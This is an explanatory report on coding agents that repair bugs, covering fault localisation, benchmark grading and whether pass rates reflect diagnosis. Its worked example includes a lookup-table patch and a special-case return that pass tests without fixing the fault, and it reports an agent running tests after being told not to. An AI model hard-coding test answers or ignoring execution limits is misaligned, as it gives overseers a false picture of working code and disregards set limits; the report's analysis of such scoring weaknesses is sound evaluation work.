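# Coding agents that repair bugs: fault localisation, code rewriting and what a pass rate shows

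## Faults, patches and the tests that judge them

Automated program repair uses software to fix bugs in other software. Older repair systems tried templates and small mechanical changes until the tests passed. Most current systems are coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit them and run commands in a loop until they submit their changes. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and limits. Researchers usually score a coding agent by running tests on the edited program. The agent's pass rate is the share of tasks on which the tests pass, called pass@1 when the agent gets a single attempt at each task.

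Pass rates have climbed steeply. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested models on a large set of real bug reports and feature requests, and the best model resolved 1.96% of them. Three years later, in *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) measured 73.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's more economical models, on a screened subset of the same tasks. Neither figure shows whether the agent found and corrected the defect or threw out the surrounding code and wrote something new, and published measurements differ on how common each is.

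In this report, a fault is a defect in the code, and a failure is the wrong behaviour it causes. A user who reports a bug describes a failure, but the fault may be in a file the user has never heard of. Fault localisation is the task of naming the file, function or line that holds the fault, without repairing it. A diagnosis is a correct account of where the fault is and why it causes the failure. A patch is the set of changes the agent submits as its repair.

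### One fault and three patches

The following Python function should return the best profit from one purchase and one later sale, given a list of daily prices. It loops through the list, stores the lowest price so far, and calculates the profit from selling at each day's price.

```python
def best_profit(prices):
    lowest = prices[0]
    best = 0
    for price in prices[1:]:
        best = max(best, price + lowest)   # the fault
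        lowest = min(lowest, price)
    return best
```

The marked line should compute `price - lowest`. Suppose the function comes with three tests, each of which runs it on one list and compares the result with the right answer:

| Prices | Right answer | Faulty function returns |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 7, 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 9, 6, 1 | 0 | 15 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the list 4, 2, 7, 3, the best trade is to buy at 2 and sell at 7. The faulty line adds those two prices and gets 9. In the falling list, the best choice is not to trade, but the function returns a profit of 15. The list with one price passes despite the fault because the loop never runs.

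*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of a small calculator that adds where it should subtract, so that 2−3 comes out as 5. Faults like this are common in this research. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which plants known faults in working programs, has a category for wrong mathematical expressions, and common tools for seeding faults swap plus and minus automatically.

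Here are three patches for the profit function. The one-character fix changes the plus to a minus:

```python
        best = max(best, price - lowest)
```

The rewrite replaces the whole function with a different algorithm:

```python
def best_profit(prices):
    best = run = 0
    for today, tomorrow in zip(prices, prices[1:]):
        run = max(0, run + tomorrow - today)
        best = max(best, run)
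    return best
```

And the lookup table stores the answers to the tests:

```python
def best_profit(prices):
    answers = {(4, 2, 7, 3): 5, (9, 6, 1): 0, (5,): 0}
    return answers[tuple(prices)]
```

Each version passes all three tests, so each adds the same amount to a pass rate. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* criticises test-only scoring in general for giving a model the same score whether it regenerates the solution, hard-codes the outputs or makes a minimal fix.

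The patches differ a great deal, though, as evidence that the agent found the fault. The one-character fix corrects the operator in the one line that was wrong, which is some reason to think that the agent found the fault. It is not proof, because the function contains only one arithmetic operator, and a crude program that swapped operators and reran the tests would produce the same patch within a few tries.

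The rewrite adds up the day-to-day price changes, resets the running total to zero whenever it turns negative, and keeps the highest total it has seen. The method is correct, and a programmer could write it from the function's name and a one-sentence description without reading the old loop. An agent that submits it may have found the plus sign and rewritten the function anyway, or may not have looked; the patch doesn't show which. The rewrite is an example of regeneration, which means replacing a function or program with a newly written solution instead of correcting the faulty part. Regeneration is the extreme case of over-editing, which means changing more code than the repair needs. A targeted edit, by contrast, changes only the code that must change to remove the fault. Regeneration can also alter behaviour that nobody complained about. On an empty list, the old function stops with an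 error while the rewrite returns 0, and none of the three tests would catch the difference.

The lookup table does not repair the fault, since it crashes when given the prices 1 and 10. Researchers call any patch that passes the available tests a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct, so the lookup table counts as one, like the other two.

### How a benchmark grades a patch

A repair benchmark is a collection of such tasks, mostly with real software in place of the profit function. The agent receives a faulty program with a bug report or a failing test, and returns a patch. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* writes the grade as F_U(C), which equals 1 if the program C passes every test in the suite U and 0 otherwise. The pass rate is the average grade over all tasks.

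SWE-bench draws its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are code changes proposed to a project's maintainers. They kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests, then split each into two parts. The test changes supplied the grading suite, and everything else became the reference patch, which is the developer's own fix, used as the standard of comparison. The researchers ran the tests with and without the reference patch and dropped every task on which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

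To grade an agent's patch, the evaluation software restores the project to its state before the developer's fix, installs it, adds the developer's tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The patch must pass every test in two groups. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the developer's fix and passed after it. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after, and including them guards against a patch that fixes one failure but causes another. A missing test counts as failed. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so typically a single test provides the direct evidence that the reported failure is gone.

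In the profit example, the two longer lists are fail-to-pass tests and the single price is a pass-to-pass test. Jimenez and colleagues would call a patch "Breaking Resolved" if it got both longer lists right but crashed on a single price, and "Partially Resolved" if it fixed only one of the longer lists and broke nothing. Both score zero, like a patch that changes nothing. The procedure never compares the agent's code with the developer's, because Jimenez and colleagues wanted to allow solutions that differ from the reference patch. This is fair to an agent that finds a good alternative repair, but it also means that rewriting the code does not in itself lower the score.

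The grading suite is separate from any tests the agent runs while it works. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, gave 200 SWE-bench tasks to two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex. Of the cases that failed the official evaluation, 81% to 100% had passed the agent's own checks.

SWE-bench Verified, one of two benchmarks that recur throughout the research on repair, is a set of 500 Python tasks from SWE-bench. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 professional developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and a severe objection from any one of them removed it. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks reviewed. The developers looked mainly for vague bug reports and tests that reject valid solutions, and much less for tests that accept wrong ones, a weakness that later work examined. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench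 Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

Defects4J is older than SWE-bench and uses Java. Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014) created it to give researchers real bugs, because so many experiments had relied on faults planted by hand. It now holds 854 active bugs from 17 projects, each with a faulty version, a fixed version and at least one triggering test that fails on the faulty version and passes on the fixed one. The maintainers also pruned each developer's fix by hand, removing refactoring and new features included in the same change. SWE-bench reference patches contain every non-test change in the pull request, so they are a less precise guide to how much code a repair needed.

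The two benchmarks also differ in what the agent sees. In repair experiments on Defects4J, the agent commonly starts from the failing test, so it knows the input and the expected answer, which is enough to write a lookup table. On SWE-bench Verified, it gets the text of the bug report and never sees the grading tests, so stored answers are harder to produce but still possible. In one task that OpenAI presents as a model of good quality, a function in the algebra library SymPy crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The bug report includes that expression and the added test checks the same one, so a patch with a special case for it could pass.

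### Working, diagnosed, and no larger than necessary

It is easy to confuse whether a repaired program works, whether the agent knew where and why it was broken, and whether the agent changed only what it needed to. Tests give evidence about whether the program works, but only for the inputs they cover. Evidence of a diagnosis has to come from elsewhere, such as the agent's written reasoning or its trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of its actions and their results. Judging whether the change was necessary requires examining the edit itself.

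In the good case, the answer to all three questions is yes. The agent works out that the marked line adds the lowest price when it should subtract it, and changes the sign. But with the profit function, any one of the answers can also be yes while the other two are no.

| What the agent does | Program works | Diagnosis | Only needed code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the new algorithm without reading the old loop | yes | no | no |
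| Explains the fault correctly, then adds a needless input check and writes `lowest - price` | no | yes | no |
| Tries `price * lowest` on the marked line as a guess, and submits it | no | no | yes |

With the operands the wrong way round, the function returns 2 for the list [4, 2, 7, 3] and 5 for the falling list, so both tests still fail even though the agent's explanation was right. Although the multiplication is useless, it is a targeted edit in the strict sense because it changes only the line that has to change.

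Coding agents can find the right file in a real repair task and still misdiagnose the bug. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examines 12 SWE-bench tasks that had simple reference patches but that no agent in the comparison had solved. The best agents found the file that the developer had changed in all 12 tasks and edited it in 10, but every patch failed. In one task, a figure in the plotting library Matplotlib doubled its resolution each time a program saved and reloaded it. The developer corrected three lines in the code that saves the figure, whereas the agent adjusted the scaling in four display files. In most of the 12 tasks, the agent either treated the symptom in this way or misjudged the scope of the fix. Smytzek and colleagues make a similar objection to ranked lists of suspicious lines, which give a location but no explanation of the fault.

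A coding agent can fail to repair a bug even when it is given a diagnosis. Shi and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna which functions or classes the developer had changed and what caused the failure, and its pass rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 73.4% to 80.0%. Faulty benchmark tests may explain some of the remaining failures, but probably not all of them.

*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence on the reverse case, in which an agent writes a working program despite a faulty understanding. The researchers took 400 trajectories of four models on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with larger repairs, and used a language model to extract every checkable statement the agents had made about the task or the existing code. An agent with access to the original project then looked for evidence for or against each statement, and the researchers checked samples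 by hand. At least 9.6% of the statements were false, and 96.7% of the trajectories that ended in a passing patch contained at least one false statement.

That last number is high because an average trajectory held 191 such statements, which made at least one false statement close to certain. Many false statements did no harm because the agent corrected itself or the patch did not depend on them, so the number does not mean that nearly all successful agents misdiagnosed the fault. Still, a pass does not prove that the agent's reasoning was sound. Wang and colleagues found passing patches in which a false belief had left a defect that the tests missed. They also traced 127 of 188 incorrect patches back to false statements, which suggests that understanding still matters.

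Whether an agent changed only what it needed to is the hardest of the three to establish, because someone has to decide what was needed. A bug can often be repaired well in more than one place, so the reference patch is an imperfect standard. Where Shi and colleagues had at least two passing patches from the same model for the same bug, the patches changed different lines in 39.3% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and 44.7% on Defects4J. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* avoids some of this difficulty by planting the faults, so that the reversal of each one is known in advance. It uses these known reversals to measure edit precision, the share of edited lines that were needed to fix the faults. It formally defines a minimal correction as the smallest set of line edits after which every test passes.

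For the profit function, the smallest set is one line, but the sign change is not the only one-line edit that qualifies. Replacing the last line with `return 5 if len(prices) == 4 else 0` also passes all three tests. Weak tests therefore make a test-based definition of "needed" unreliable.

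## Fault localisation as a task of its own

In a fault-localisation experiment, researchers ask a system only for the location of a fault and compare its answer with the known position, so they have no edit to judge. Coding agents are close to perfect at this on short programs, whereas poor scores alongside their high pass rates would have suggested a great deal of rewriting. Their scores are much lower in real projects, partly because the search is harder and partly because researchers count different things as a correct answer.

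### Scoring lines by the tests that run them

The best-known older technique, spectrum-based localisation, involves no reading of the code. A tool runs the test suite, records which lines each test executes, and treats a line as suspicious if failing tests run it and passing tests mostly do not. Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund studied the technique's accuracy in a 2007 paper that recent systems such as *CuraLoc* (2026) still cite. A widely used formula called Ochiai turns the record into a score:

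score of a line = (failing tests that run it) / √(all failing tests × all tests that run it)

A line scores 1 if every failing test runs it and no passing test does, and 0 if no failing test runs it.

The profit function came with two failing tests and one passing test, whose input is a list with a single price. Suppose a third failing test uses the prices 1 and 10, for which the right answer is 9 and the faulty function returns 11. All three failing tests run every line of the function, while the passing test runs every line except the two inside the loop.

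| Line | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lowest = prices[0]` | 3 | 1 | 0.87 |
| `best = 0` | 3 | 1 | 0.87 |
| `for price in prices[1:]:` | 3 | 1 | 0.87 |
| `best = max(best, price + lowest)` | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| `lowest = min(lowest, price)` | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| `return best` | 3 | 1 | 0.87 |

The lines inside the loop score 3/√(3×3), which is 1, and the others score 3/√(3×4), or about 0.87. The faulty line ties for first with the harmless line below it. More tests would not separate the two, because any normal pass through the loop runs both.

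Some tests would even make the result less clear. For the prices 0 and 5, the right profit is 5, and the faulty function also returns 5, since adding zero gives the same result as subtracting it. Adding this second passing test lowers the loop lines to 0.87 and the rest to 0.77, so the gap narrows. A programmer would break the tie by reading the two lines to see which one calculates a profit wrongly, but the test record has no information about what the function is for.

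Researchers usually grade ranked lists like this one by Top-N accuracy, the share of bugs for which a correct location appears among the first N answers. Some papers call it acc@k and report the number of bugs instead of the share. Another measure, reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the position of the first correct answer, so a fault in fourth place scores 1/4.

Ties complicate both measures. If the tool lists the harmless loop line ahead of the faulty line it is tied with, the profit function counts as a failure at Top-1 and a success at Top-2, with a reciprocal rank of 1/2. If the faulty line comes first, the function counts as a success at both, with a reciprocal rank of 1. Some researchers average the tied positions, which would place the fault at 1.5. Kang, An and Yoo (2023), in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of LLM-Based Explainable Fault Localization*, keep the tool's order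 because they think this is closer to a developer's experience of the tool.

### Language models that search for the fault

A language model can break such a tie by reading the code, but a large project has far more code than a model can read at once. Localisers that use a language model therefore need a way to choose which code to give it.

Kang and colleagues' system, AutoFL, starts from a failing test. Its first prompt contains the test's code up to the point of failure, the error message and a shortened record of the function calls that led to the error. The model can then call four search functions, which list the classes the failing test ran, list the methods it ran, return a method's code and return a method's documentation. After at most ten calls, the model explains how the failure came about. In response to a second prompt, it names the methods most likely to contain the bug, without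 further searching. Like Ochiai, AutoFL uses a record of what the failing test ran, but it needs no passing tests.

The model's answers vary from run to run, so AutoFL repeats the process five times. For each run, it divides one point equally among the methods named, and a method's final score is its average over the five runs. Suppose two runs name only method B, two name B and one other method, and one leaves B out. B then scores (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/5, or 0.6. Kang and colleagues also use the highest score as a measure of confidence. On Defects4J, it correlated at 0.57 with whether the first answer was right.

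With GPT-3.5, AutoFL ranked a faulty method first for 19.7% more Defects4J bugs than Ochiai did, but Ochiai did better when a faulty method anywhere in the top three or top five counted. Those results are from 2023, and current models are far stronger. The study is still useful because Kang and colleagues graded the explanations as well as the locations. They rated five explanations for each of 60 bugs and found that about 20% of the explanations accurately described how the bug happened. For 56.7% of the bugs, at least one of the five explanations was accurate.

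In one example from Kang and colleagues, the model found the right location but gave a doubtful explanation. A method for comparing objects in a Java library treated the decimal numbers 2.0 and 2.00 as different. The model made four function calls and correctly named the `append` method, which the developer had changed. According to Kang and colleagues' summary, the model explained that the method compared references to the numbers instead of their values. Java's equality check for these numbers does compare values, but it also requires the same number of decimal places. A repair based on either explanation might well work, and a Top-1 score would count the answer as correct because it measures only the location.

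A bug report from a user usually comes without a failing test, so there is no record of executed code to narrow the search. LocAgent, which Chen, Tang and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead gives the model a graph of the project. Its nodes are directories, files, classes and functions, and its links show which ones contain, import, call or inherit from others. The model searches for names related to the bug report and follows the links from there. If a user complained about a wrong figure on a trading summary page, for example, the model could start from the function that draws the page and follow its calls to `best_profit`, a name the user would never have seen.

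Newer localisers score well. In *SHERLOC*, Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) combined a reasoning model with a small set of search tools and reached 84.33% accuracy with the first answer on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of SWE-bench tasks. Like Smytzek and colleagues, they argue that a location alone is not a diagnosis. Shi and colleagues found no consistent gain in repair from six recent localisers, so a better list of locations does not guarantee a better repair.

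### Planted faults in short programs

The strongest evidence that agents can find faults comes from programs small enough to read in full. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) planted faults in correct Python solutions to 150 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each fault changed one expression on one line and was one of five kinds: a number off by one, a wrong arithmetic operator, a wrong logical condition, a wrong variable, or a constant returned in place of a calculated result. One of the faulty programs closely resembles the profit function and has the same plus sign where the minus should be.

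After discarding changes that caused no test to fail, the researchers had 610 faults in 144 programs. The programs were short, with a median of 19 lines even among the hard problems. The researchers gave the agent the problem description and the code with numbered lines, and told it in the prompt that the code contained exactly one planted bug. Without seeing the tests, the agent had to report the one line most likely to contain the bug and explain its choice.

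An agent might do well here simply because it remembered the published solutions. To make the code less familiar, Daxerer and colleagues rewrote every program in five ways that left its behaviour unchanged:

- They replaced variable names with single letters.
- They wrote numbers and expressions in longer equivalent forms, so that 0 might become 7 - 7.
- They restructured loops and wrapped conditions in double negations.
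- They inserted code that had no effect, along with distracting comments, which increased the median line count by 400%.
- They chained all these kinds of change together and moved some of the code into new functions.

A rewritten program was kept only if the correct version still passed every test, the faulty version failed at the same point as before, and restoring the original expression removed the failure. This left 3,022 programs.

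The three agents used OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6 and the open-weight Qwen 3.8. Each agent tried each program twice in each of three settings, for a total of 65,376 runs. In the first setting, the agent had only the text and no tools. In the second, it could run its own scripts or step through the program in a debugger, which pauses a program so that the user can inspect its variables. In the third, it had the same tools and was told to use them before deciding.

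| Agent | Originals, no tools | Rewritten, no tools | Rewritten, tools optional | Rewritten, tools encouraged | Tokens per run on rewritten programs, no tools → encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 98.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 2,000 → 55,000 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 5,000 → 73,500 |
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1,700 → 32,200 |

These scores leave little room for a debugger to help. Encouraging the agents to use one raised Luna 6's score on the rewritten programs by 2.1 percentage points and Qwen 3.8's by 1.3 points, but they used 27.0 and 14.7 times as many tokens. Sol 6.1 also used more tokens, but its score did not improve. When the tools were optional, the agents used the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs on rewritten programs. Sol 6.1 and Qwen 3.8 usually ran a short script instead, while Luna 6 answered without any tool in 87.9% of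 runs. Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 still kept most or all of the improvement seen when they were encouraged to use the debugger.

The agents made few errors. Renaming variables and adding useless code barely affected them, but restructured loops and double negations lowered the scores of Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 by between 2.1 and 3.8 points. In about 70% of the new errors, the agent wrongly identified a doubly negated condition as the fault, although such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines. The mistake is understandable because a double negation looks like tampering, and some of the planted faults did add or remove a negation.

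Daxerer and colleagues also checked the explanations in a sample of correct answers, using a language model to help and having a researcher verify the results. In 59 of 60 answers that named the exact line, the explanation identified the planted fault. The researchers counted an answer as correct even if it named a different line of the same statement, because the rewriting often split a statement across several lines. The explanation was right in 133 of 135 such answers. Counting only the exact line would have lowered Luna 6's score on the rewritten programs from 96.7% to 89.4%, mostly by rejecting answers that correctly explained the fault.

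Earlier results on rewritten code were much worse. Haroon and colleagues found that when code was changed without affecting its behaviour, models missed 78% of the faults they had previously located. Daxerer and colleagues point out that the programs in that study averaged 250 lines and most of the models dated from March 2025. The earlier study also counted only faults that a model had found in the original program, so its scores could only go down.

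Memory may still have helped the newer agents. The dataset consists of public problems from before July 2024, and the rewriting changed the code but not the problem description. An agent that recognises a problem can recall the standard solution and look for where the faulty program differs from it. This works only if the agent knows what the correct program looks like, and few real projects have a standard solution. The experiment still shows that current agents can find and explain a fault in a short program almost every time, so when one of them rewrites a function of this size, it is probably not because it couldn't find the fault.

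### From one function to a whole project

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested fault localisation on Defects4J, where the search is harder. They gave agents the name and code of a failing test and access to the project's files, and asked them to find the faulty lines. The agents could not run the project and saw no error messages. The best results came from Claude Opus 4.5 with a prompt that made it state its premises and trace whether each suspicious piece of code could cause the failure.

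Ugare and Chandra scored the answers in two ways. The strict score counts a bug as found only if the agent's answers overlap every separate block of code that the developer changed. The lenient score requires them to overlap at least one block.

| Bugs | Strict, Top-1 | Strict, Top-5 | Lenient, Top-1 | Lenient, Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 bugs whose source files fit in the model's context | 53.5% | 72.1% | 72.1% | 88.4% |
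| 90 bugs sampled from 14 projects | 34.4% | 47.8% | 58.9% | 68.9% |

The structured prompt raised Opus 4.5's strict Top-5 score on the larger sample from 43.3% to 47.8%. It did not help the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score fell from 31.1% to 30.0%. Both models are older than the ones that Daxerer and colleagues tested, so some of the difference between the two studies' results comes from a year of progress in models.

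Program size probably explains much of the rest. Accuracy was about 20 points lower on the larger sample, where many source files were too long for the model to read whole. The two samples contain different bugs, so size may not account for the entire drop, but the model's errors also suggest that size matters. In one case, the test called a parser for spreadsheet files, but the fault was in a separate class that held the parser's settings, and the model consistently overlooked that class. Bugs that spanned several files were also harder. By contrast, the agent can check every line of a 13-line LeetCode program, and even a random guess would be right about 8% of the time.

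An agent also has more reason to rely on memory in a large project. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) rewrote whole projects from SWE-bench Verified without changing their behaviour. Pass@1 fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, depending on the model. The agents also took more actions, and more than 80% of the extra actions were for exploring the project and locating the relevant code. In the LeetCode experiment, rewriting lowered each agent's overall localisation accuracy by at most 1.5 points. A pass rate and a localisation score are not directly comparable, but the results suggest that agents navigate well-known projects partly by recognising names and layouts.

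The LeetCode agents also had a better description of the problem. They were told exactly what the program should do, with example inputs and outputs, and that one line was wrong. A failing test in Defects4J shows the right behaviour for one case, and the agent has to work out the general rule from the code. A user's bug report may describe only a symptom. Neither study varied the description while keeping the code the same, so it is hard to say how many points the better description added.

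### What counts as the right place

The scoring rule alone can change the results substantially. On the 90 Defects4J bugs, the same first answers from Opus 4.5 scored 34.4% under the strict rule and 58.9% under the lenient one. If a developer's fix touched three distant parts of a project, a single answer could find the main fault and still fail the strict rule. In five of the 90 bugs, the fix had more than five separate blocks, so no list of five precise locations could succeed. The LeetCode programs each had one fault on one line, so the lenient score is the fairer comparison. Even the lenient score counts only locations in the developer's fix as correct, although another correct repair may be somewhere else.

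The lowest published numbers come from *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which instead tests how well agents find the code that someone would need to read to resolve a bug report. The benchmark has 848 tasks from 203 projects, which average 759 files and about 180,000 lines. The agent returns a ranked list of five regions, each a range of lines in a file, and does not have to write a patch.

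To decide which lines were relevant, Zhang and colleagues collected at least two successful repair runs for each task, from models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. They started with the lines that every successful run had read. A language model then added lines that only some runs had read but that seemed important, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The relevant code averaged 1,578 lines in 4.3 files per task, while the developers' patches changed an average of 1.4 files. Most of the relevant lines are useful background that a repair would not change.

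Five general-purpose agents running on GPT-5.4, including Claude Code and Codex, found 64% to 68% of the relevant files but only 14% to 19% of the relevant lines. The line percentages are little evidence of whether the agents found the fault, even though they are much lower than the LeetCode scores. To cover 1,578 lines with five regions, an agent's regions would have to average more than 300 lines, and most agents return regions closer in size to a single function. CoSIL, a localiser that often returns whole files, covered 79% of the relevant lines.

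In one task described by Zhang and colleagues, Codex and LocAgent both located the fault, but neither covered more than half of the relevant lines. A function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn multiplied two 32-bit integers, and the product overflowed when the inputs were large. The fix was to convert the numbers to a floating-point type before multiplying them. The relevant code consisted of 21 lines in and around the end of the function and five lines in a test file. Codex returned an eight-line region containing the faulty statement, along with the lines in the test file, and scored 50% for line coverage. LocAgent also returned a region containing the faulty statement but left out the test file, so it scored 38% for lines and 50% for files.

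The same task shows that a bug report may contain little that a simple search can use. The report used common words like "overflow" and "warning", so two of the three keyword and text-similarity tools in the comparison returned only general files such as contribution guides and issue templates. The third found the right file but ranked it below four such templates. All the agents that searched the project step by step found the right function.

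Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the missing lines mattered for repair. On 150 tasks, they showed a repair agent only the regions of the project that another system had selected. The agent solved 59.7% of the tasks when it could see all the relevant lines, 48.0% when it could see only Claude Code's five regions, and 4.7% when it could see only random regions. Claude Code had covered about 15% of the relevant lines across the benchmark, so it had evidently selected the ones that mattered most. The benchmark has no separate score for the lines that the developer changed, which would be the closest equivalent to the LeetCode measure.

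Asking people which code is relevant gives a very different coverage figure. In *CONTEXTBENCH* (2026), experienced developers started from each reference patch, traced the code it depended on, and kept only what a repair would need, about 460 lines per task. Its coverage measure included everything an agent looked at during a full repair attempt, with no limit of five regions, and the five agents compared covered 46% to 61% of the relevant lines. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, covered 61%, compared with 15% in SWE-Explore. A weaker model does not explain the lower score, because the agent ran on GPT-5 in *CONTEXTBENCH* and on the newer GPT-5.4 in SWE-Explore.

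## How a coding agent gets from bug report to patch

A coding agent that repairs a bug only has to submit a patch. Unlike a localiser, it does not have to name a location or state a cause, so researchers must infer any diagnosis from its trajectory or its edit.

### One repair, step by step

Suppose `best_profit` belongs to a larger trading program. A user reports that the summary page shows a best profit of 9 for the prices 4, 2, 7 and 3, when the answer should be 5. A smooth repair might go like this:

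| Step | What the agent does | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the project for "best profit" | A label in `summary.py` |
| 2 | Opens `summary.py` | Code that prints the result of `best_profit(prices)` |
| 3 | Finds and opens `trades.py` | The function, including the line with the plus sign |
| 4 | Runs a short script that calls the function on the user's prices | 9 |
| 5 | Changes the plus to a minus | The edited file |
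| 6 | Runs the script again | 5 |
| 7 | Runs the project's existing tests | All pass |
| 8 | Submits the patch | |

The scaffold adds the result of each step to the model's input, and the model chooses its next action. It can skip the script, run the tests first, or go back to reading if a test fails. Lin and colleagues summarise the loop as inspecting the code, proposing a patch, running tests and revising. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025) recorded four agents working on 404 bugs. Reading and searching made up 43% of Claude Code's actions, compiling and testing 27%, and editing 22%.

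The steps in the table are good evidence that the agent diagnosed the bug, because it reproduced the wrong figure and then changed only the faulty operator. If it had rewritten the whole function in step 5, every other step could have been the same, but the trajectory would show only that the agent had read the faulty line, not whether it had detected anything wrong with it.

Some prompts do ask for a diagnosis. Nashid and colleagues told their agents to "diagnose root cause" before fixing anything, but they defined success as no compilation errors and no failing tests, so an agent could skip the diagnosis and still succeed. Agents often explain their thinking as they work, and these notes are usually the best available evidence of their reasoning. But Wang and colleagues collected false statements that show the notes can be wrong even in runs that pass.

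*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) divides each trajectory, the record of an agent's steps during a repair, into diagnosis, reproduction of the failure, hypothesis, first substantial edit and verification. A failed verification counts as the start of a new round. In one case, a SymPy bug produced a wrong answer when dividing polynomials. The agent, SWE-agent, searched for the function `apart`, reproduced the failure, and decided that the code was using integer division where it needed to allow fractions. Its patch compares a simplified value with the original and keeps the original number type if the two differ. The developer had instead corrected a utility function that converts fractions to polynomials.

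SWE-agent's patch passed, though Majgaonkar and colleagues describe it as defensive programming that shows less mathematical knowledge than the developer's fix. The agent's idea of the cause was good enough to produce a working check, but it is hard to say whether it was correct. An agent can also reproduce a failure without identifying its cause. Two other agents, OpenHands and Prometheus, reproduced this one and blamed the way `apart` handled symbols. OpenHands even got the expected output from its own test cases before its patch failed one of the project's unit tests.

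An agent that is failing to fix a bug tends to keep going. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed trajectories had 12.6% to 82.5% more steps on average than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark.

### Agentless and the fixed order

In an older design, the model doesn't choose its own steps. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) always localises the bug first, then repairs it, then validates the patch. Xia, Deng and colleagues thought the models of the time were too easily confused to plan 30 or 40 actions themselves.

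Agentless first gives the model the bug report and the names of the project's files, and prompts it to list those that may contain the bug. It combines this list with the results of a text-similarity search and keeps three files. It then gives the model only the class and function headers from those files, and the model selects which to examine. Given the code for those classes and functions, the model identifies the places to edit. Agentless repeats this last step four times in case one answer is wrong.

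The model writes ten patches for each of the four sets of locations, 40 in all. It also writes tests meant to reproduce the reported failure. Agentless keeps the patches that break the fewest existing tests, removes those that fail the reproduction test, and submits the most common patch among the rest.

With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.00% of SWE-bench Lite at an average cost of $0.70 per task. SWE-agent, using the same model, solved 18.33% at $2.53 per task. Current agents score much higher than both, but the comparison shows that a system could repair bugs competitively without choosing its own steps.

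Agentless works in a fixed order, so it produces lists of files, functions and edit locations before it writes any code. A researcher could grade each list like a localiser's answer, whereas the free loop leaves no such record. However, no step requires Agentless to give the bug's cause. Unlike a free agent, it also cannot return to localisation when the tests suggest that it chose the wrong place.

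Agentless also has less opportunity to regenerate code than an agent that chooses its own steps, which can usually overwrite a whole file. The model receives the chosen locations with ten lines of context on either side, and returns short pieces of old code with their replacements. Xia and colleagues chose this format so that the model would make small edits instead of rewriting all the code.

The reproduction tests were a weak point because more than half of them would have rejected the developer's own fix. Agentless produced a test for 213 of the 300 tasks, and all 213 detected a problem in the original code. When Xia and colleagues applied the developer's fix, only 94 showed the problem as resolved.

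### What running the code adds

Modern agents run code often. In 7,745 public trajectories, Lin and colleagues counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task, ranging from 2.0 for mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.2 to 18.7 for OpenHands with two models. To find out how much this helps, they had Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 4.5) and Codex (using GPT-5.2) attempt the same tasks with and without permission to run tests and project scripts. Each row of the table covers 100 tasks.

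| Agent and benchmark | Pass rate, execution forbidden | Pass rate, execution allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, SWE-bench Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, SWE-bench Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, SWE-bench Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex, SWE-bench Verified | 73% | 75% |

Forbidding execution lowered the share of tasks solved by an average of 1.25 percentage points. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with 100 tasks per comparison, a real loss of a few points could easily go undetected. At first, the ban relied on an instruction and missing software packages, and Claude Code still tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task. When Lin and colleagues blocked the commands themselves, Claude Code solved 63% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, four points less than with full access.

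The savings depended on the agent. Without execution, Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and finished in about half the time. Codex used 13.5% fewer tokens on SWE-bench Lite and only 0.9% fewer on SWE-bench Verified.

One reason for the small effect is that the agents rarely needed to run code to find the right file. On tasks that Claude Code solved both with and without execution, it edited at least one of the developer's files 97.4% of the time with execution and 98.3% without. It ran code before its first edit in 55% of these tasks, but only about half of those runs returned anything that pointed to a location. This fits the LeetCode experiment, in which agents found nearly all the planted faults by reading alone.

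Another reason is that many repairs involve little revision. The two commercial agents made a single edit in 54% to 66% of cases. Claude Code made 2.8 times as many edits overall when it could run tests, but its success rate was almost the same. Most of the patches that failed the official evaluation had already passed the agent's own tests, so more testing of the same kind would probably not have fixed them.

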